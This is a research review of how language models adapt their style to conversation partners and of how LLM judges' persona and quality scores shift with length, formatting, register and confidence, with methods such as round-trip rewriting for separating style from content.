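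The noun figure is a poor measure of style. Someone who asks about a "script" will usually get an answer containing that word, and a persona can repeat "hive" without becoming any less formal. Function words depend less on topic, but message length can still affect them. Longer messages are more likely to contain a negation, for example, and if they also get longer replies, "not" will tend to appear in both the message and the reply even when the model isn't adapting to its partner.

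*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) compared GPT-4o's replies in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with the user's last message and with a random message from a different conversation. It measured similarity from 0 to 1 across ten word categories, mostly function words. Replies scored on average 0.068 higher with their own user's message than with the random one. In terms of prepositions, GPT-4o's rate was closer to its own user's than to a random user's by about 1.4 per 100 words.

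Random messages are usually about a different topic, so this comparison doesn't separate style from topic either. The effect was largest for prepositions and articles, which Chen and colleagues consider topic-related. When they examined how users adapted, the similarity was about three times as large in conversations about coding as in those that fitted none of their topic categories. They did not report this breakdown for the model, but topic probably inflates its figure too.

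### Change over the course of a conversation

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, with a similarity advantage of 0.171. The advantage then fell to about 0.068 and showed no trend over the next ten turns. Blevins found no consistent trend across languages. ChatGPT's noun matching rose slightly over the turns in English and fell sharply in Chinese, while its function-word matching rose in Russian and fell in Portuguese.

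Accommodation can't explain a steady decline in persona-drift scores if the model adapts in its first reply and then keeps the same distance from its partner, because it then affects the score from the beginning. A steady decline would require the partner's own style to change, as when Ines's partner starts typing in lower case, or some other process that builds up over the turns.

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, did find gradual change. They gave GPT-4o 17 manners of speaking, such as "anxious and scattered" or "poetic and evocative", and had the resulting agents talk to each other. Every conversation was about "What makes a day a good day?", so topic differences could explain much less of the similarity than in WildChat.

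The researchers took grammatical patterns from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the other agent had used them in the first half. They then did the same with the first half of an unrelated conversation. For a pattern of average frequency, their statistical model gives about a 14% chance of finding it in the same conversation and 12% in the unrelated one. In human telephone calls, the chances are about 6% and 5%. The odds are higher in the same conversation by a similar proportion, 22% for the agents and 26% for people. Adaptation is detectable even when a model has instructions about its style, but it affects only about one pattern in fifty.

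To follow the change over time, Kandra and colleagues generated 506 usable conversations between a "smooth and reassuring" agent and an "analytical and precise" one. The agents' grammar grew steadily more alike, changing most near the start. But this analysis did not compare them with unrelated partners. Both agents may have been returning to GPT-4o's usual way of writing, much as the characters in *Persistent Personas?* moved toward their models' default. That would make them converge even if neither responded to the other.

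The time courses may also differ because of whether the model was given a style to follow. GPT-4o had no prescribed style in most WildChat conversations, so it could match the user immediately, whereas an agent with one might adapt to its partner more slowly. Testing this would require the same partner to talk to models with and without a prescribed style.

### The same request in another register

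The best way to control for topic is to reword a message without changing its meaning. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) did this with 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. One version added features that linguists associate more with women: hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", words like "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed or replaced these features. Human reviewers checked 60 of the rewrites, and the majority judged that 57 still asked for the same thing as the original.

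The more direct version of each request produced more formal documents in all three categories. Both versions set the same task, so topic can't explain the difference. But the formality of a request only weakly predicted the formality of the reply. For emails, it explained just 3.7% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.19). The hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers, yet the replies were not significantly more polite. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models set their level of politeness by the type of document. A partner's wording could have more influence in a casual chat, which has fewer conventions than a resignation letter.

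Request length explained 6.5% of the variation in reply length for emails, 19% for job applications and 33% for resignation letters, though the last figure comes from only 27 original requests. These links may be due to content, because a longer request often supplies more facts for the document to include.

In the WildChat conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, the median user message was 18 tokens long and the median GPT-4o reply was 271. The model clearly doesn't match a terse user's length, but it might still give terse users shorter answers than talkative ones, which the study didn't test.

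Length and formality are therefore the largest gaps for persona studies. The evidence on length comes from replies with a strict limit or from requests whose content may explain the link, and the evidence on formality comes from single documents. None of these studies measured slang, emoji, capitalisation or layout as separate features, although a reader would probably notice these first in Ines's casual reply. None tracked a persona's formality while its partner moved from careful prose to chat. Ines's shift of 4 units toward casual is invented, and there is no measured figure for it yet, so researchers running a direct test would need to measure how far real replies move before deciding how much to rewrite.

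## Tests that rewrite answers while keeping their content

How much a style change affects a persona score also depends on how sensitive the judge is to style. Researchers can measure this sensitivity with a content-preserving rewrite, a version of an answer that should differ from the original only in style or length. If the rewrite keeps the content, any systematic change in the verdict is due to style or length. Such tests date back to at least 2023, but in the ones described below, judges assess how good or correct an answer is, not how well it fits a persona.

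### Longer answers with nothing added

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported an early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original one. As judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the repetitive version about nine times in ten, and GPT-4 did so less than one time in ten. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues automated such tests with a framework called CALM, which alters answers in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as making them wordier, and measures how often the judge's decision stays the same.

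A judge can pass or fail a padding test for the wrong reason. It may choose the longer answer because it favours length or because it rates the extra sentences as useful. It may choose the shorter one because it detects the padding or because it favours short answers regardless of what they omit.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two kinds of answer pairs to test for length bias. In the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an elaborated version, averaging 178 words, that added no new facts. In the 25 truncation pairs, the judge compared a complete answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge biased toward length would choose the longer answer in both kinds of pairs, and one biased toward brevity would choose the shorter. A judge that evaluates content would choose the complete answer in the truncation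 pairs, but would call the expansion pairs ties or lean toward the base answer.

In the table, the preference for longer answers is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no preference. The preference for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) works the same way.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, expansion pairs | Chose the complete answer, truncation pairs | Preference for markdown over plain prose |
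|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answer even when it added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to choose the shorter answer in the expansion pairs but chose the complete one in every truncation pair, so a preference for brevity doesn't fully explain its choices.

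Claude's lean comes to only six pairs out of 50, which may be chance. The expansion pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them Gemini's attempted expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the base answer counted as the longer one in those 16. The paper also still includes a summary claim that all five judges prefer conciseness, which the corrected figures contradict.

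The preference also depended on the judge's instructions. When the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. Adding a five-part rubric and showing each pair in both orders raised the scores to +0.14 and +0.28. The rubric includes completeness, so the judges may have credited elaboration. Persona judges usually work from a rubric too, so their sensitivity to length could differ from that of the same model under a bare prompt.

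In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer a longer answer to a correct one. They built 2,092 pairs, each with a correct answer and an answer containing one planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. Each pair has three versions. The plain version is the original pair. For the padded version, GPT-4o stretched only the flawed answer to about twice its length and kept the error. For the polished version, it made both answers more formal and authoritative while keeping their length within 20% of the original. The judge could not declare a tie.

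Li and colleagues mainly measure the share of pairs on which the judge picks the correct answer in both the plain and the altered version. A judge that is already wrong about the plain pair fails whatever the rewrite does, so this share doesn't measure the change in accuracy. They also report how often the verdict stayed the same, right or wrong, which is a better guide to the effect of the rewrite.

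| Judge | Same verdict after polishing | Correct both times (polishing) | Same verdict after padding | Correct both times (padding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.6% | 82.8% | 58.6% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.1% | 95.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 90.3% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.4% | 93.2% | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.0% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
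| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |

Padding changed 41% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-4o changed its verdict on a third of the pairs, although it showed almost no length preference in the expansion pairs. The prompts may explain part of this, since Li and colleagues asked the judges for the more "accurate, complete, and reliable" answer and allowed no ties.

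Some of the verdicts may have changed because padding hid errors, rather than because of a bias toward longer answers. An error is harder to find in twice as much text. A persona judge could likewise miss one false claim about Ines's past in the middle of a long reply.

Some recent evidence suggests the length effect is small. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges and roughly 541,000 judgments that put verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge, which the auditors consider negligible. This finding and the padding test's could both hold if judges mostly ignore length when answers differ in obvious ways and rely on it when the difference is subtle. The errors planted in the padding test were deliberately subtle.

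### Layout and polish

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges*. Soumik presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders so that any preference for the first answer would cancel out. All the judges except Llama and GPT-4o preferred markdown by 0.68 or more.

The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time (+1.00). On creative writing, Claude had no preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to +0.25, and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only ten questions, but the results suggest that judges find markdown helpful in technical answers. Its effect on a persona's score could therefore depend on what the user asks for, such as a recipe or a childhood memory.

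To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik concludes that four of the judges are biased. Llama's 73% understates its preference, because it called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose prose in only 3%. The human figure isn't a precise standard, because the two people agreed on just 53% of the pairs, one of them had designed the test, and Soumik excluded a third who had picked the first answer every time. Even so, the gap for the Gemini models is probably too wide to be explained by two readers' tastes.

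The test did not compare formal with casual wording, which Soumik lists among its limits. The polished pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* come closer to that comparison, since GPT-4o rewrote them for formality and tone. Polishing changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts, which might suggest that register has little effect on judges' verdicts.

But GPT-4o polished both answers in each pair. A strong preference for formal prose would give a judge no reason to change its choice, because both answers had become more formal. The test therefore measures whether polish distracts a judge from an error, and it can't detect a preference for one register over another. Such a preference would directly affect the scores of a persona judge that compares Ines's formal answer at turn 2 with her casual answer at turn 40.

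### Confidence in an absolute score

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to persona scoring. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. It rewrote each paper in four ways: with wording typical of native or of non-native English writers, and with high or low confidence. Six model reviewers then rated one version at a time from 1 to 10.

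Confident wording had a strong effect in the same direction across the reviewers. Native versus non-native wording had a much smaller effect, which varied by model. Style can therefore influence absolute scores as well as choices between two answers. A judge can also be sensitive to some features of style and almost unaffected by others, which a single measure of style sensitivity would not show.

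The result depends on the quality of the rewrites, and it is difficult to change a text's confidence without changing its claims. The low-confidence versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the high-confidence versions. In a printed sample from the paper's own introduction, the original describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The low-confidence version describes the method as "seeking to preserve" the content, which is a weaker claim because the attempt could fail. The low-confidence versions also scored the lowest of the four on an automatic measure of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. Removing the hedges and other markers of certainty raised the score to 0.935.

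*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by contrast, tests whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In these tests, removing a hedge changes the claim's meaning and should change the verdict. The two papers therefore disagree over whether a reviewer who marks down a hedged claim is making a mistake. The choice between "nah" and "I would advise against" raises the same problem with Ines.

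Polishing carries a similar risk. In a quarter of the pairs that Li and colleagues built, the planted error is an overclaim, made by removing hedges from a correct statement. If GPT-4o then rewrites the correct answer in a more authoritative tone, it could remove the same hedges and make that answer wrong too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models change how certain a statement sounds when they turn scientific findings into news or paraphrase radiology reports.

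### Rewriting twice

Unintended changes can affect a score much more than the change a researcher wants to measure. An example in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts with a lower-case answer about the history of first-person shooter games. Asked to make the answer longer and change nothing else, GPT-4o also turned it into tidy prose. The score rose from 0.117 to 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038 from length. When GPT-4o shortened the new version, the prose stayed tidy and the score fell only to 0.147. Comparing the two tidy versions gives a gain from length of about 0.007.

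The scores came from a reward model, a model trained to give each answer a number for its quality, which developers use in training other models. Reber and colleagues turned the comparison of the two rewrites into a general method, called RATE. It works as follows:

1. Label each original answer $y_i$ with $w_i = 1$ if it has the feature of interest, such as being long, and $w_i = 0$ if it doesn't.
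2. Have a language model rewrite the answer so that it has the opposite value, with everything else unchanged.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original value. This is the round-trip rewrite.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it. The original answer's score plays no part.

Write $R(y)$ for the score of answer $y$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ to value $w$. For the $n_0$ answers that began without the feature, the estimated effect is

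$$\hat\tau_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

For the $n_1$ answers that began with it, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers:

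$$\hat\tau = \frac{n_0\hat\tau_0 + n_1\hat\tau_1}{n_0+n_1}$$

The two parts can differ because adding a feature to answers that lack it may not have the same effect as removing it from answers that have it.

Suppose a judge would give one of Ines's formal replies a 4.0. Any rewrite tidies her punctuation, which raises the score by 0.3, and casual wording lowers it by 0.5. The casual rewrite then scores 3.8, and the round-trip rewrite, which is formal again but tidier, scores 4.3. Comparing the casual rewrite with the original gives a penalty of 0.2, which is too small because the gain from tidying offsets part of it. Comparing it with the round-trip rewrite, which was tidied too, gives the correct penalty of 0.5.

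The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that they add to the score independently of everything else. Under these assumptions, the score splits into a part $A(w,z)$, for the target feature $w$ and the features $z$ that rewriting leaves alone, and a part $B(e)$, for the features $e$ that rewriting may disturb. The difference between the two rewrites is

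$$[A(1,z) + B(e')] - [A(0,z) + B(e'')]$$

Since $e'$ and $e''$ follow the same distribution, the two $B$ terms cancel on average, and only the effect of the target feature remains.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote its opening and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The round-trip rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives 0. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero and the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

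The first assumption is doubtful for formality because formal rewrites tend to add words and casual ones tend to drop them, as with Ines's two answers. The unintended change in length then depends on the direction of the rewrite, and RATE would attribute its effect to formality. Keeping every version within a fixed range of lengths, as Li and colleagues did when polishing, would reduce this problem. The second assumption fails if typos lower scores more in a formal letter than in a chat message, because the effect of typos then depends on the feature under study.

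Lost content is a lesser problem for the comparison. If the first rewrite drops Ines's thirty years of beekeeping and the second doesn't restore them, both versions lack them and the loss tends to cancel out, but the comparison is no longer about the reply she gave. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to make more positive a reply that apologized for not understanding the term "task rabbit". Its rewrite instead explained what Task Rabbit is. The round-trip version kept the explanation, so the two rewrites matched each other much better than either matched the original. Researchers who use round trips still have to check the rewrites against the original.

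### How much of length bias remains

RATE gave much smaller effects of length for existing reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. In ordinary data, longer answers often differ from shorter ones in other ways, such as being more helpful or more complex, and a simple comparison counts the effects of all these differences as effects of length. A regression of persona scores on reply length can be biased in the same way if it omits other qualities that change with length.

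In the paper's eight randomly chosen length examples, a single rewrite makes the longer version score higher every time, by 0.019 on average. With the round-trip correction, the longer version scores higher in five, and the average difference falls to 0.002. The sample is small, but it shows that most of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting itself.

RATE's results are compatible with the large effects of padding on GPT-4o-mini and Llama. RATE's results concern reward models, which have their own training, whereas Li and colleagues tested general models instructed to choose between answers. The padding test also lengthened only the wrong answer, and the extra text could have hidden the error. Given both sets of results, it is unsafe to assume that a persona judge rewards or ignores length without testing that judge.

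### From answer quality to persona fit

Preferences between two answers can't be converted into points on a persona scale. Suppose a judge's underlying ratings for two versions of an answer are 4.02 and 4.00. If it has to choose between them, it may pick the first every time, which gives a preference of +1.00. If it rates each version separately in whole numbers, both receive a 4 and the effect disappears. The markdown preference of +0.76 therefore shows that layout often decides close comparisons, but not how many points a persona would lose if its layout changed. Li and colleagues note that their conditions would have to be redefined for judges that give scores.

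The effect of style may also reverse when a model judges persona consistency instead of answer quality. A model may give a beekeeping guide a higher quality score for headings and bullet points, but it could mark them down when judging whether a reply sounds like Ines, because people rarely talk in bullet points. Confident wording raised the ratings of research papers, but it should lower the score of Casey, the anxious student whose description calls for apologies and second thoughts.

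*A Judge Should Know What Changed* defines an edit as preserving what a judge is measuring if the correct verdict stays the same under the criterion in use. Rewriting a claim in another register meets this definition when the criterion is whether the claim fits its evidence, but not when it is tone.

The paper also gives a reason not to trust a judge merely because its verdict is stable. It tested seven judges on edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the meaning. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. A persona judge that gives both of Ines's answers a 5 may be ignoring her style, or it may be missing changes in content too, and would give a 5 even if she started recommending weekly inspections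 in January.

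## Experiments that change speaking style and then score personality

Rewriting tests keep an answer's content nearly fixed, but in most of them the judge rates the answer's quality. A few studies come closer to persona scoring by having a model speak in different styles and a judge rate its personality. These studies have less control over content, because the model is given instructions about style but not about what to say.

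### One speaker under 54 prompts

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* varies three parts of a speaker's prompt at once. Of the six personality conditions, one specifies no personality, and each of the others lists adjectives for a high level of one Big Five trait, such as "efficient, organized, planful" for Conscientiousness. The speaker's role is a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. The prompt either leaves the style open or asks the speaker to make its expressions "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible".

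The experiment has 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. GPT-5.2 wrote both sides of each conversation, but only the speaker under study received a personality or a style. The researchers generated 20 ten-turn dialogues per combination in each language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each complete dialogue and rated the speaker from 1 to 5 on all five traits.

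The judge's prompt lists tone, word choice and interaction style as the primary evidence, and it defines Conscientiousness partly by "structured responses". A judge that rates a neatly organised reply as more conscientious is therefore following its instructions. This way of scoring suits a study of the impression a speaker gives.

### How much of the variation comes from style

For each trait, the researchers compared dialogues generated without a trait instruction to dialogues generated with an instruction to show a high level of that trait, using 360 English dialogues across all roles and styles. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in ratings into parts due to each factor, to combinations of factors, and to chance differences between dialogues from the same prompt.

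The analysis yields two numbers for each factor. $F$ compares the variation between conditions with the variation between dialogues from the same prompt, so a value near 1 means that the factor did no more than chance would. Omega-squared ($\omega^2$) estimates what share of all the variation in the ratings belongs to the factor:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{df\,(F-1)}{\sum_i df_i F_i + df_{\text{error}} + 1}$$

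For a single factor, $df$ is the number of conditions minus one, so it is 2 for the three styles. The sum runs over all the factors and their combinations, and $df_{\text{error}}$ is 342. For style and Conscientiousness, the published $F$ values give

$$\omega^2 = \frac{2\,(300.635-1)}{1126.5+342+1} \approx 0.408$$

Style thus accounts for about 41% of the variation in the Conscientiousness ratings.

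| Rated trait | Trait instruction: $F$, $\omega^2$ | Role: $F$, $\omega^2$ | Style: $F$, $\omega^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 552.6, 0.305 | 224.2, 0.247 | 36.9, 0.040 |
| Conscientiousness | 101.7, 0.069 | 66.5, 0.089 | 300.6, 0.408 |
| Extraversion | 314.5, 0.212 | 142.2, 0.191 | 203.9, 0.274 |
| Agreeableness | 131.0, 0.117 | 41.6, 0.073 | 224.8, 0.402 |
| Neuroticism | 3444.5, 0.685 | 193.1, 0.076 | 130.6, 0.052 |

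Style had its largest effects on Conscientiousness and Agreeableness, where it accounted for far more of the variation than the instruction to have the trait. It also accounted for slightly more of the variation in Extraversion. For Neuroticism, the trait instruction had a much larger effect than style. In ordinary chat with no trait specified, the emotional style raised Agreeableness and lowered Conscientiousness and emotional stability. The rational style raised Conscientiousness and lowered Extraversion and Openness.

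These shares depend on which conditions the researchers included. In the chat role alone, style accounts for 64% of the variation in Conscientiousness. Adding the two shop roles lowers that share to 41%, because scores also differ between roles and because the emotional style hurt conscientious speakers' scores less in the shop.

Style can also explain a large share of the variation in ratings without changing them much. If every rational dialogue scored 5 and every emotional one scored 4, style would explain all the variation, just as it would if the emotional dialogues scored 2. The paper shows the average ratings only in radar charts, so its tables don't show how many points the judge's rating changes when the style changes.

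The Neuroticism result partly reflects the scale's upper limit. In chat, every speaker told to be neurotic received the maximum rating, whatever its style. An emotional style may have made some of these speakers seem more anxious, but their ratings could not go any higher. All of style's measured effect on Neuroticism in chat therefore came from speakers without the trait instruction.

### Agreement with a second judge

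To check that the ratings didn't depend on Gemini, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini also rate the English dialogues. The two judges' ratings of individual dialogues correlated at 0.90 for Neuroticism, 0.82 for Extraversion, 0.77 for Conscientiousness, 0.76 for Openness and only 0.50 for Agreeableness.

The low correlation for Agreeableness may overstate how much the judges disagreed. When the researchers averaged the ratings within each of the 54 conditions, the judges typically differed by only 0.3 points on this trait, compared with 0.57 on Extraversion. Perhaps most of the speakers were polite, so the ratings lay close together and small disagreements had a large effect on the correlation. But Agreeableness is one of the two traits for which style mattered most, and the analysis of variance uses only Gemini's ratings, so style might explain less of the variation in o3-mini's.

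The researchers warn that agreement between two models doesn't establish that people would rate the speakers the same way. Two judges can agree because they share a bias. If both rate speakers as warmer when they use exclamation marks, their ratings will correlate well.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, compared judges with people on the simpler question of which of two speakers shows more of a given trait. When prompts set the speakers' personalities, three judge models picked the speaker with the higher assigned level 63.7% of the time on average, and people did so 73.3% of the time. The gap is uncertain because people rated only 50 of the dialogues and could answer "I don't know". Still, the judges may have missed some signs of personality that human readers noticed.

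### Instructing a style and rewriting a reply

The factorial study is hard to use as evidence about surface style, mainly because the speaker changed what it said along with how it said it. The paper prints two conversations between Alice and Mary, with no trait specified for Alice. In the emotional version, Alice confides that she is lonely and overwhelmed, and Mary helps her write a message to her sister. In the rational version, Mary can't decide which of her tasks to do first, and Alice gives her a formula for ranking them and a schedule for Monday.

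The conversations diverge with Alice's first reply, and Mary's responses increase the difference. Alice needs help in the first conversation and provides it in the second, so even a judge that ignored style completely would have good reason to rate the first Alice as more neurotic and the second as more conscientious.

The difference between the two ratings combines an effect of style and an effect of content. The factorial study measures only their sum, the total effect of the style instruction. To separate them, researchers would need a version in which Alice makes the same confession in measured prose. "The loneliness gets louder at night" might become "I feel lonelier at night." If the emotional Alice received a 5 for Neuroticism, the rational one a 2 and the measured confession a 4, then one point of the difference would come from style and two from content. If the measured confession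 also received a 5, all three points would come from content.

The total effect could even be smaller than the surface effect. A rational instruction might make a speaker's prose look conscientious but also lead the speaker to suggest cutting corners, and these two effects on the rating would partly cancel out. The 41% share for Conscientiousness is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of surface style.

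Length probably explains little of the result. The example prompt in the paper limits each reply to 40 words, and both versions of Alice mostly write between 30 and 40. The limit makes it easier to separate the effect of style from that of length, but the study therefore can't show what happens when a speaker becomes terse.

Rewriting a fixed text preserves more of the evidence about its author. *Secret Keepers* (2024) tested whether known links between people's personalities and their word choices survive when a model rephrases their texts. In the original texts, for example, extraverts used more words for positive emotions and social life. GPT-3.5 and Gemini appeared to preserve most of the expected links, while Llama 2 preserved fewer. But a rewrite can keep the story and still change the author's style more than a researcher intends. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models revised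 300 personal narratives in response to a general request to improve them, and every model significantly changed all 13 measured features of style.

### An introvert and an extrovert explain a poem

Another experiment comes closer to changing only speaking style, though partly by accident. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) used GPT-4o mini to build two poetry experts, one with an introverted personality and the other with an extroverted one, to answer questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". The researchers wrote 94 questions, from simple ones with answers in the text to ones that required interpretation.

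A Gemini model labelled each response "Introvert" or "Extrovert" and gave a short reason. Its prompt described extroverts as "sociable, talkative, assertive, and active". The extroverted agent wrote longer replies on average, used friendlier language and included emojis in all its conversations. A human expert judged that both agents gave the same information for each question.

The judge nevertheless labelled both agents as mostly introverted. The extroverted agent received the "Extrovert" label more often, but by only 4 points. The judge's most common reason was some version of "detailed explanation", followed by reasons such as "written communication" and "analytical". "Friendly" was more prominent among the reasons for the introverted agent than among those for the extroverted one.

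If the content was the same, this suggests that a visible change in style and length barely affected the label. But the judge had only two labels, which could not show that one agent seemed less introverted than the other. The task probably also limits how extroverted an agent can seem, since a careful explanation of a poem sounds studious even with emojis.

Length could also have affected the label in both directions. Under the judge's definition, a talkative reply is evidence of extraversion. If the judge also treats detail as evidence of introversion, the extra sentences may count toward both labels and largely cancel out. A small overall effect of length therefore doesn't mean that length has no influence on the judge, and another judge might weigh the same sentences differently.

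The comparison is also somewhat confounded, because both prompts describe a "friendly" expert but only the introvert's asks for deep knowledge, quotations from the poem and little repetition. The claim that both agents gave the same information is doubtful. The paper prints two answers about anaphora, the repetition of a word at the start of successive lines or clauses. One cites a repeated "begin", and the other cites lines that start with "And".

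Jayakumar and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased toward introversion. They point to a separate personality classifier that also rated both agents as introverted. Its training data contained 7,134 introverted users and only 1,920 extroverted ones, but this isn't evidence of what Gemini learned. Alternatively, extraversion may be hard to detect in writing. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) asked five models whether human texts showed each Big Five trait, and Extraversion was one of the two hardest to identify. Adding detailed trait descriptions made the models more likely to report that a trait was present. The poetry judge had a short definition of extraversion and still leaned toward introversion, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task and the prompt.

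### What the judge's reasons can prove

The judge often referred to "detailed explanation" when giving reasons for labeling both agents introverts. This shows that it associated detail with the label when it wrote its reasons, but it doesn't prove that a less detailed answer would have received a different label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges mention what influences them. Six models chose between two answers and gave a reason. The researchers kept the answers fixed but labelled one as old (1950) and the other as new (2025), then swapped the labels. The swap changed the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two creative texts by 71 percentage points. For GPT-4o on factual questions, the change was 30 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons.

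Emojis or length may have affected a judge's score even if its explanation never mentions them, and a mention doesn't prove that they did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared judges' explanations of their verdicts on the same summaries, with and without misleading labels about whether a language model had written them. The explanations often shifted toward the label while the verdict stayed the same, so the new explanation can't be what determined the verdict.

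The factorial study's prompt also requires the judge to write each score before the reason for it. A language model generates text in order, so the written reason can't have influenced the score, although hidden reasoning beforehand could have influenced both.

A judge's reasons are still useful for finding mistakes and choosing what to test. If the reasons often mention detail, a researcher can shorten the explanations, keep the facts and see whether the labels change. This test would have been more informative for the poetry agents than counting the judge's reasons.

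### From a trait rating to a consistency score

A change in a trait rating isn't yet a change in persona consistency, because the effect depends on the persona. Suppose a speaker should have a trait at level $t$, and the judge rates it at $s$, both from 1 to 5. A simple consistency score is

$$C = 5 - |s-t|$$

If an emotional style lowers the Conscientiousness rating from 4 to 3, the consistency score of a highly organised persona ($t = 5$) falls from 4 to 3, and that of a careless persona ($t = 1$) rises from 2 to 3. If the description doesn't mention how organised the persona is, the trait shouldn't count, and the score should stay the same. An average over many personas could therefore show no change even if style strongly affected individual scores.

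Cho and colleagues use a similar calculation to train speakers. A judge estimates all five traits from a reply on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reply loses points for its distance from the target profile:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat b_k-b_k)^2}$$

Here $b_k$ is the target for trait $k$, and $\hat b_k$ is the judge's estimate. If a speaker matches its profile perfectly and a change of style moves one estimate by 30 points, $D$ rises from 0 to 13.4. If the estimate for another trait was already 40 points off, the same change raises $D$ only from 17.9 to 22.4. The change in style therefore raises $D$ about three times as much for the speaker that matched its profile as for the one that already missed it.

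Most persona judges read the description and give an overall rating rather than calculating a distance, and they may not distinguish between traits. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* tested this by pairing replies with the wrong profile. When the wrong profile was the exact opposite, such as low instead of high Agreeableness, GPT-5.4 scored a correct pairing above an incorrect one about 99% of the time (counting ties as half). When the mismatch involved a different trait, this fell to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these mismatches may not be real errors, since an extraverted reply can also be agreeable. But if a judge confuses the two traits, a warmer style could raise an extraverted persona's consistency score even though warmth isn't part of its description.

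The same paper proposes PRISM, a method that limits the weight of style. A model separately estimates the probability that a reply fits a given persona in its approach to the task, its stance toward the other speaker and its linguistic style. The final score is the average of the three estimates. As in PersonaGym, averaging reduces the effect of a drop in the style estimate, provided the change in style doesn't affect the other two.

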